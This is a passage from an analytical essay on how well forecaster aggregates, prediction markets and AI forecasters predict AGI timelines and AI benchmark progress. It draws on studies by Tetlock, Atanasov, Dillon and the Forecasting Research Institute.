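| Year with a 50% chance | 2034 | 2041 | 2060 |

The two latest answers, 2050 and 2060, pull up the average of the median dates. The middle of the eight dates is 2038.

In 2023 Samotsvety gave almost the same probability to AGI by 2030 as it had given a few months earlier to AGI by late 2042. It attributes the increase to more time spent on the subject, experience with the latest AI systems and less reliance on general historical rates. But the definition had also changed. The 2022 question required AI to transform the world roughly as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would. In 2023 the AI only had to pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts.

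Samotsvety warns that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year, and that members interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. The 2022 answers allow a rough check on the second problem, because five of the eleven members had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined. These five put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 26%, fairly close to the full group's 32%. But they put the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would take over by 2100 at 14%, compared with the full group's 25%. Five people are too few to be sure, but such selection may affect forecasts of danger more than forecasts of dates.

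### How a prediction market sets a price

A poll uses a formula to combine forecasters' stated probabilities, while in a prediction market the latest price serves as the aggregate. Traditional prediction markets use a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers post offers and trade when their offers match.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, and the lowest offer to sell is 38 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make 12 cents on each contract, so they buy all that are for sale at that price. They may then buy from sellers who want more, raising the price until it reaches 50 cents, other traders sell enough to stop the rise, or the buyer runs out of money. The price therefore depends on how much people are willing to bet as well as on what they believe. Ten rich optimists can outweigh a hundred poorer sceptics, even though a simple average of their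 forecasts would be close to the sceptics' view.

Some markets have an automated market maker instead, a program that is always ready to trade. Under the rule that the Good Judgment Project used, the price depends on the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought:

p = e^(q_yes/b) / [e^(q_yes/b) + e^(q_no/b)]

The constant b controls how fast the price moves. Each "yes" share adds 1/b to the log odds. With b at 250 and a starting price of 50%, buying 100 "yes" shares raises the price to 59.9%.

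### Markets against polls

Atanasov and colleagues' *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports the first large experiment to compare prediction markets with prediction polls. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a double-auction market, a poll in which they worked alone, or one in which they worked in teams. The participants forecast 261 world events over two seasons. Teams had up to 15 members, and the comparison excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

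In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But the team polls beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters, then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

Dana and colleagues collected both market prices and stated probabilities from the same 535 people, who gave a probability each time they placed an order. Across 113 questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.227 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. A simple average of the stated probabilities scored 0.283, but weighting and extremizing them improved the score to 0.210. The difference between 0.227 and 0.210 could be due to chance. Combining prices with stated probabilities also scored 0.210, and this improvement on prices alone was statistically significant, which suggests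 that the stated probabilities contained information that prices did not reflect.

In the tournament's last season, Atanasov and colleagues compared ordinary forecasters and superforecasters in team polls and in markets with an automated market maker.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls, weighted and extremized | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

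Superforecasters lowered the score by about 21%, while the difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant. The researchers had not assigned superforecasters to methods at random, since most stayed with the one they had used before. Still, the choice of people seems to matter more than the choice between a market and a poll. Superforecasters were better than the others at telling events that would happen from those that would not, but they were no better calibrated.

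### Thin trading, distant payoffs and manipulation

A double auction needs many traders to work well. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either a double auction or a market with an automated market maker. The automated market maker was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.211 compared with 0.245 for the double auction. The double auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and soon after a question opened.

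Interest rates also make market prices less reliable for distant events. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2050 and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A contract with a 50% chance of paying $1 in 24 years is worth about 20 cents today. The trader will therefore buy "yes" only below 20 cents, and "no" only when the "yes" price is above 80 cents. Any price in between can persist, even if every trader thinks the right probability is 50%. For a contract that ends in 2030, the range is only 43 to 57 cents. Paying interest on traders' stakes would reduce the problem, but it would not help in a market on human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

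Some traders try to move a price rather than make a profit. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied trading on Intrade during the 2012 US presidential election, when a trader who bet very heavily on Mitt Romney may have been trying to make Romney's chances look better. Dana and colleagues note that such attempts usually fail because other traders can profit by betting against a false price. This protection is weaker for AGI markets, where that profit may be decades away. It also depends on the market's size. In the Good Judgment Project's market, each trader started with $10,000 of play money, enough to move one question from 50% to about 66%.

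### Experts and superforecasters

AI researchers know what current systems can do and which problems remain unsolved, while superforecasters have a record of turning evidence into accurate probabilities. In the earlier research that Atanasov and colleagues review, education, professional experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with accuracy, and superforecasters were more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

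Superforecasters' records seem to be a reason to give their forecasts more weight, but 80,000 Hours points out that they earned those records on near-term current events, and the same skill may not extend to distant and very unusual ones. Superforecasters typically start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which works badly if AI has no good precedent.

Good track records don't guarantee agreement either. In October 2022, superforecasters in another tournament gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Three months later, Samotsvety's members gave AGI a 31% chance by the same year. The definitions differed, and ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, but these seem unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap. The two groups probably also differed in how seriously they already took AI.

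This kind of selection also affects experts, since people who expect AI to matter are more likely to work on it and to answer surveys about it. Suppose half of a profession gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance and the other half gives it 10%. The true average is 25%, but if the first half is three times as likely to respond, the survey average will be 32.5%, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

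The AI Futures Project noted that participants in its 2025 forecasting exercise had fairly short timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. The choice of participants can therefore shift an aggregate even on questions that resolve within a year.

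Discounting everyone who already thinks AI matters would be a mistake, because some of them reached that view by studying it. An aggregate can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of selection. The formula for correlated errors suggests a reasonable compromise of averaging within each group and then giving the groups similar weight, so that a large group of like-minded people doesn't dominate. Publishing the groups' results separately is also worthwhile.

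### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model with software that guides it through research. Sometimes several copies of the model work on different parts of a question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a trial in which FutureSearch's system forecast whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US will halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8, whereas a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

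According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters in 2026 equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, including those in ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. General models were only about six months behind specialised systems.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well language models forecast real events. A reader of the Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. This makes the test harder for the model, since a crowd's median is usually more accurate than a typical member.

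The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest between people and AI systems on about fifty questions. In the spring of 2026, humans finished first and second, and an AI from the company Preseen finished third. Partway through the summer contest, that AI was fortieth, and only two of the ten best humans from the spring were in the top ten again. Fifty questions are too few to rank the leaders reliably, but enough to show that people and AI now compete at about the same level.

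An accurate AI forecaster may add little to an aggregate if its errors are similar to those of the other forecasters. If an AI is exactly as accurate as a large human crowd and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the two forecasts lowers the error variance by 35%, but with a correlation of 0.9 it falls by only 5%. On the question about infections, FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. They may agree because all three are right, but they may also have used the same public evidence in the same way.

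Different AI systems can also share errors. In one test with older models, the combined forecasts of twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people. The models' average probability was well above 50%, but only about half of the events happened. Adding more models with the same bias toward "yes" would not remove that bias. Human forecasters' errors will also become more correlated if most of them consult the same two or three AI systems.

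AI forecasters remain weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before Astral Codex Ten's article and found that the systems did much worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers there thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

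Policy questions are harder still because they ask about causes. A party might win because the economy is already bad, so a crash could be likely after its victory even if the victory didn't cause it. To study this, the Institute is using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

It is also unclear how far to trust AI systems' forecasts about AI, because these systems, like the best human forecasters, have underestimated its progress. Telling a system to assume that AGI will arrive soon doesn't solve the problem because, according to the Institute's researchers, the system then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption would imply.

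## How well calibrated are aggregates, and does accuracy last over long horizons?

Platforms and markets have settled enough short-range questions to show how closely their probabilities match events. Analysts usually present this record in a calibration chart. They group similar forecasts, such as those from 60% to 70%, and plot one point per group, with the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

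Overconfident forecasters produce a line flatter than the diagonal. For example, events they give a 10% chance might happen 20% of the time, and events they give a 90% chance might happen 80% of the time. Underconfident forecasters produce a steeper line. If the whole line is below the diagonal, events happen less often than forecast at every probability level.

A point can also miss the diagonal by chance. If 20 independent events each have a 70% chance, the share that happens has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so a point at 60% or 80% would not be surprising. With 400 events, the standard error is 2.3 points. Some charts draw a 50% interval around each point, and about half of these intervals should miss the diagonal even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

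### The record on settled questions

*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (Dillon, 2021) examined Metaculus's Community Prediction on 798 resolved yes-or-no questions. For forecasts made less than a year before resolution, events happened about as often as predicted, and the average Brier score was 0.151. Always answering 32%, roughly the share of Metaculus questions that resolved "yes" at the time, would have earned a worse score of about 0.22.

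Metaculus's track-record page has given an average of 0.126 over the full time that questions were open. A reader of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* later got 0.092 from the same page for about the same questions and asked whether something had changed, which is a reason for some caution about any single published average.

Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts also looked only one to six months ahead, according to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019). In a note to that review, Open Philanthropy describes the project's unpublished fourth-year report, which measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as guessing. Superforecasters did much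 better, and they were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

The largest recent study of markets is by Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, and covers 353 million trades in 429,000 yes-or-no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. With p for the price and q for the frequency with which events happened, Le fitted

ln(q / (1 − q)) = c + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

When c is close to zero, b is the extremizing factor that would have corrected the prices. A value above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and a value below 1 means they were too extreme. The table shows b for Kalshi prices, grouped by how long was left before the contract closed.

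| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12 to 24 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Prices of political contracts were too close to 50 cents at almost every horizon, on both Polymarket and Kalshi. Judging by the calibration slope alone, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it closed had about an 83% chance of paying out. In five of the six subjects, prices were also too close to 50 cents more than a month ahead. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also finds that the calibration of sports contracts changes sharply with the time left.

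These results rest on fewer independent events than trades. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades came from 6,609 contracts, many of which presumably depended on the same elections. Le estimates that about half of the raw variation in b is noise.

### What a good overall chart can hide

Errors in different subjects can cancel out when a calibration chart combines them. Among Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents, Le estimates that political events happened 89% of the time and weather events 69%. If half of the contracts at that price were about politics and half about weather, a combined chart would show 79%, which is close to the 75% expected under perfect calibration, even though political prices were 14 points too low and weather prices 6 points too high.

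Metaculus's accuracy also varies by subject. The average Brier score is about 0.04 for the category at the 5th percentile and 0.45 for the one at the 95th. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Categories with few questions probably account for some of this range, but the overall average is still a poor guide to accuracy in any one category.

Mistakes about small probabilities are even easier to miss. If events given a 1% chance happen 3% of the time, a government relying on those forecasts would underestimate the risk by a factor of three, yet the error adds only (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004, to the Brier score. The error would also be hard to see on a calibration chart that groups forecasts into ten-point ranges, because the 1% forecasts would be pooled with all the others below 10%.

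Bettors often pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that accurate markets may therefore still be miscalibrated near 0% and 100%. Le's data don't show how large this miscalibration is for remote risks, because the analysis leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents.

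### Time to resolution on forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, accuracy fell only slightly as forecasts were made further ahead. Dillon found a Brier score of 0.151 for forecasts made in the last year before resolution, 0.167 for those made one to two years before, and 0.169 for those made more than two years before. Few questions in the longest-horizon group had horizons above five years.

PredictionBook, an older site where hobbyists record predictions, has more long-range data. Dillon collected 47,548 predictions from it, including 1,369 made more than five years ahead. Brier scores improved as the horizon lengthened, from 0.162 for predictions made less than a year ahead to 0.140 for those made more than five years ahead.

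When analysts compare forecasts on the same question, those made closer to resolution are more accurate. Comparing short- and long-range scores across different questions can be misleading, because many of the long-range questions concerned unlikely events, on which a low probability usually earns a good score. Estimates of how far ahead PredictionBook forecasts remain better than chance are 18 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another, so the data can't support a general limit.

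Dillon also found that distant events happened less often than forecasters expected. A rough correction fitted to experienced PredictionBook users lowers a 50% forecast to 45% for questions that resolve in less than a year, 35% for one to three years, and 32% for more than five years.

Much of this effect may come from how Dillon grouped the predictions, so the correction may not apply to forecasts of AGI. Dillon grouped them by the time until the question actually resolved. A question such as "Will this happen within ten years?" can resolve early if the answer is "yes", but resolves only after the full ten years if the answer is "no". Many of the "yes" answers to long-range questions are therefore counted in the short-range groups.

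This effect can be large. Suppose forecasters correctly give many events a 50% chance of happening within ten years, with the same hazard every year. About 29% of the events will happen in the first five years and 21% in the next five, while 50% will not happen by the deadline. Of the questions that take more than five years to resolve, only 21/71, or about 29%, will resolve "yes". So correct forecasts would look far too high, by even more than Dillon found. Questions with a fixed settlement date, such as the price of oil on a given day, don't have this problem, and PredictionBook has both kinds. Grouping forecasts by their original deadline would remove the bias.

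### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on longer horizons comes from a side project of Philip Tetlock's research on expert political judgement. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists in world politics how likely various events were to happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last deadline passed in 2022.

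Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. The 34 participants in 1997 included 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in borders and secession. Each time, participants judged whether each of 21 countries and other groups would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

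The researchers compared the forecasts with two simple rules. One gives every event a probability of 0%, as if nothing will change. The other gives every event a probability equal to the share of events that happened within the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | Always 0% | Always the true share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
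| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These Brier scores get worse over longer horizons partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five. Comparing the forecasters with a rule that always predicts the true share of events is more informative. At 25 years, proliferation specialists still had about half the rule's error. On borders, forecasters' error was about a third lower than the rule's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25, and specialists did no better than other forecasters.

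*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same team's reply to commentators, shows a similar contrast in AUC. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for proliferation specialists and from 0.93 to 0.89 for non-specialists. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

Specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than non-specialists, but this result rests on about 15 specialists and three countries, which is not much to generalise from. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. On average, specialists gave these three a 71% to 75% chance over 25 years, while non-specialists gave them 51% to 54%. Specialists also gave Iran 52%, and they would have kept their advantage if Iran had tested a weapon. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects so that forecasters had a chance of doing well, and they acknowledge that the questions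 were easy and the period fairly calm.

Tetlock and colleagues drew 500 random groups of each size and found that a large enough group beat both the typical individual and the true-share rule at every horizon. Aggregation helped most at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate method designed to combine people's separate information. The elaborate method did better at 5 and 10 years. They suggest that over 25 years forecasters differ mostly because of random error, not because they know different things. If so, there is little reason to extremize a forecast for 2050.

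Most people who gave at least a 10% chance within five years also raised their probabilities for longer periods by less than a constant hazard implies. With a constant hazard, a 10% chance within five years becomes 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, within 25. Proliferation specialists came closest to this pattern.

Tetlock and colleagues extrapolated the trend in Brier scores to 50 and 100 years. On this projection, proliferation specialists would still easily beat a forecaster who always says 50%, while forecasts about borders would stop beating that forecaster soon after 50 years. But always saying 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events. It scores 0.25 at any horizon, whereas predicting that no country would acquire nuclear weapons scored 0.12 over 25 years.

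### Why long-range records are scarce and hard to read

Muehlhauser looked for older long-range forecasts to score and concluded that little could be learned from them. Many were too vague, such as a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Most lacked probabilities, and few could be compared with a simple rule.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Muehlhauser wrote the review, commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, but that study also had problems. It treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would *first* happen. A 1975 forecast of which deep-space antennas would be operating in 1985 therefore counted as 13 years wrong, because the antennas were already operating in 1972.

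Better records will take time. Metaculus opened in 2015, so it can't have a scored 20-year forecast before 2035. Asking more questions now would help less than their number suggests, because their outcomes will share causes. Dillon points out that the pandemic probably affected many forecasts made in 2015 on unrelated subjects. The previous section's formula for correlated forecasters also applies to questions. If the errors on 200 questions have an average correlation of 0.1, the questions provide only about as much evidence as ten independent ones. Shared causes are harder to avoid over long horizons, because 200 forecasts from 2026 to 2046 all depend on the same two decades, whereas a platform can spread one-year questions over 20 different years.

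Questions that ask when an event will happen add another bias, because they settle only once it happens. Suppose forecasters answer 100 such questions, and each event has a 5% chance of happening every year. If the forecasts are perfect, every median is about 13.5 years away. After five years, about 23 of the events have happened, all well before their median dates. Scoring only those 23 would make the forecasts look far too late.

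The solution is to count the unsettled questions as well. Perfect forecasters would have given each event a 23% chance of happening within five years, and 23 of the 100 events happened in that time. An analysis of date forecasts that leaves out the unsettled questions will almost always make the forecasters look too conservative.

### From one-year questions to 2050

A forecast for the end of 2050 depends on the hazard rate in each of the next 24 years. Writing h for each year's hazard, the probability is

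P = 1 − (1 − h_2027) × (1 − h_2028) × … × (1 − h_2050)

One-year questions test how well forecasters estimate the first of these hazards. Suppose a group correctly gives an event a 3% chance in 2027 and assumes that the hazard will stay the same. It will then forecast a 52% chance that the event happens by the end of 2050. The correct figure would be 23% if the hazard in later years is really 1%, and 77% if it is 6%, although the group's one-year forecast was correct in both cases.

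There is still a good argument that forecasting skill carries over to long horizons. Starting from base rates, adding up risks correctly and distinguishing a 10% chance from a 20% chance are useful over any period. In the proliferation data, the specialists were more accurate than others at both 5 and 25 years, and more consistent in how they compounded risk. Tetlock and colleagues add that giving past records no weight would make sense only if we were certain that some break in history had made them worthless.

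As the previous section noted about superforecasters, skill with near-term events may not extend to distant and unusual ones. Tetlock and colleagues cite gains of 8% to 12% from training forecasters and 25% to 40% from selecting superforecasters, but these come from short-range work. Even three years may be enough to reduce the superforecasters' advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics that were asked in a 2022 tournament and settled by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters did about as well as subject experts. Dan Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* found that the record of people who made predictions decades ahead was quite bad overall.

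Whether skill lasts probably depends on the subject. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators Tetlock's team replied to, suggests that experts help most when events follow regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. Building a nuclear weapon takes known technical steps, while borders change in many different ways. AGI has something in common with both, because forecasters can track the chips and money going into AI, but nobody has a reliable list of the steps that remain.

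A strong record on one-year forecasts is therefore a reason to trust a group's forecast for 2027. It is a weaker reason to prefer the group's forecast for 2050 over that of a group with a poor record, and it does not show that events the group gives a 50% chance by 2050 will happen half the time. Forecasts with deadlines five or ten years away would be a better test, provided the score includes every question asked and not only those that settled early.

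## How accurate have aggregates been about AI progress?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050, but some questions about benchmark scores, company revenue and particular achievements have resolved. Most aggregates underestimated benchmark scores, some by a wide margin, though a few came very close.

People were predicting human-level AI long before there were platforms to score forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 of these predictions and found that they most often put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts disagreed widely with one another. The paper also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The predictions suggest that "in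 about twenty years" is an easy default answer, but because they were made separately, they are little help in judging aggregates.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

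In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% a year later, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecasters expected in recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower in recognising images altered to fool an AI.

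The 12.7% forecast for MATH was too low only because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved. Until then the record had been about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been 29 June. Still, the forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, a prediction Steinhardt had found surprisingly bold, and AI got there three years early.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but doesn't explain the MATH miss. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, was 90% sure that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for a separate forecast without the limit, and the team put the chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026 at only about one in four.

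Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, judged that Metaculus had come close on both MATH and MMLU, while the MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's forecast. MATH scores reached 69.6% by mid-2023. The community median shown on the page for Metaculus' settled question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, is 76.3%, so forecasters slightly overestimated progress after recently seeing a huge jump.

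Another Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), asked for the best score by 2025. The community forecast at closing was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. People could already look up the latest scores by then, so the close match is almost no evidence of foresight.

Forecasts about other aspects of AI had more mixed results. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 settled questions from a set of 111 that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Their horizons ran from six months to more than six years. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could be chance. About 70% of the final forecasts beat a maximally uncertain one. The average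 logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's settled questions about quantities, so AI seems to have been harder to forecast than most subjects.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams through four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines with the Institute, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

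By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the accuracy results that September. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that then occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
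| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Some participants knew about the earlier misses, and one cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress. But in the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, and a system scored 50.3% at about the same time. They later raised that figure, but not by enough.

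The domain experts clearly did better than the superforecasters on AI, but it is less clear that this was because they understood it better. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and there the experts did worse. For example, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have expected more progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture. This would fit with the two groups' similar accuracy across all 38 questions.

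The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a typical participant and one at the 84th percentile. Individual participants were no more accurate than predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median may have been more accurate than predicting no change, though the evidence is weak, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. These comparisons cover all 38 questions. On the four AI results, aggregation probably helped much less, because most participants were wrong in the same direction.

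### Forecasts for 2025

The next large test came from people who followed AI closely. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people, conducted from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues did. Epoch AI later compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

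| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
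| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the one for SWE-bench was too high. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, also overestimated SWE-bench scores. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

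The FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's analysis, the median before the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median after it was about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups partly cancelled these errors and produced a forecast of 40%. Fifteen forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overshot by more, with a median of 65.7%.

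Some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. They gave 60% and 65% to smaller increases in the ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and OpenAI made both.

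The revenue forecast had the largest error. Respondents were shown a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. A better figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old data account for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest is because revenue grew faster than expected, to about 4.8 times its previous level in a year.

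Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did, which is quite good, but for revenue only 58% did.

### Settled questions from LEAP

Several of LEAP's questions ask for the highest score achieved by the end of 2030. Because that score can only rise, a forecast can be shown to be too low before then. Murphy and colleagues report that in the summer of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 19%, the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports actual scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, a panel member who was more bullish than most of the others,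 had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately afterwards, matching the 2030 forecast. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the two results may come from different sets of problems.

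A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the 33% came from 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 raised the collective total by two. The experts' forecast was still too low, but a modest improvement can look large on a test of 15 problems.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a software task can take a human before the model's success rate falls below 80%. In the spring of 2026 the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts in LEAP for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and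 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and close to the other two, more than seven months before the end of the year.

Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion, may be too high.

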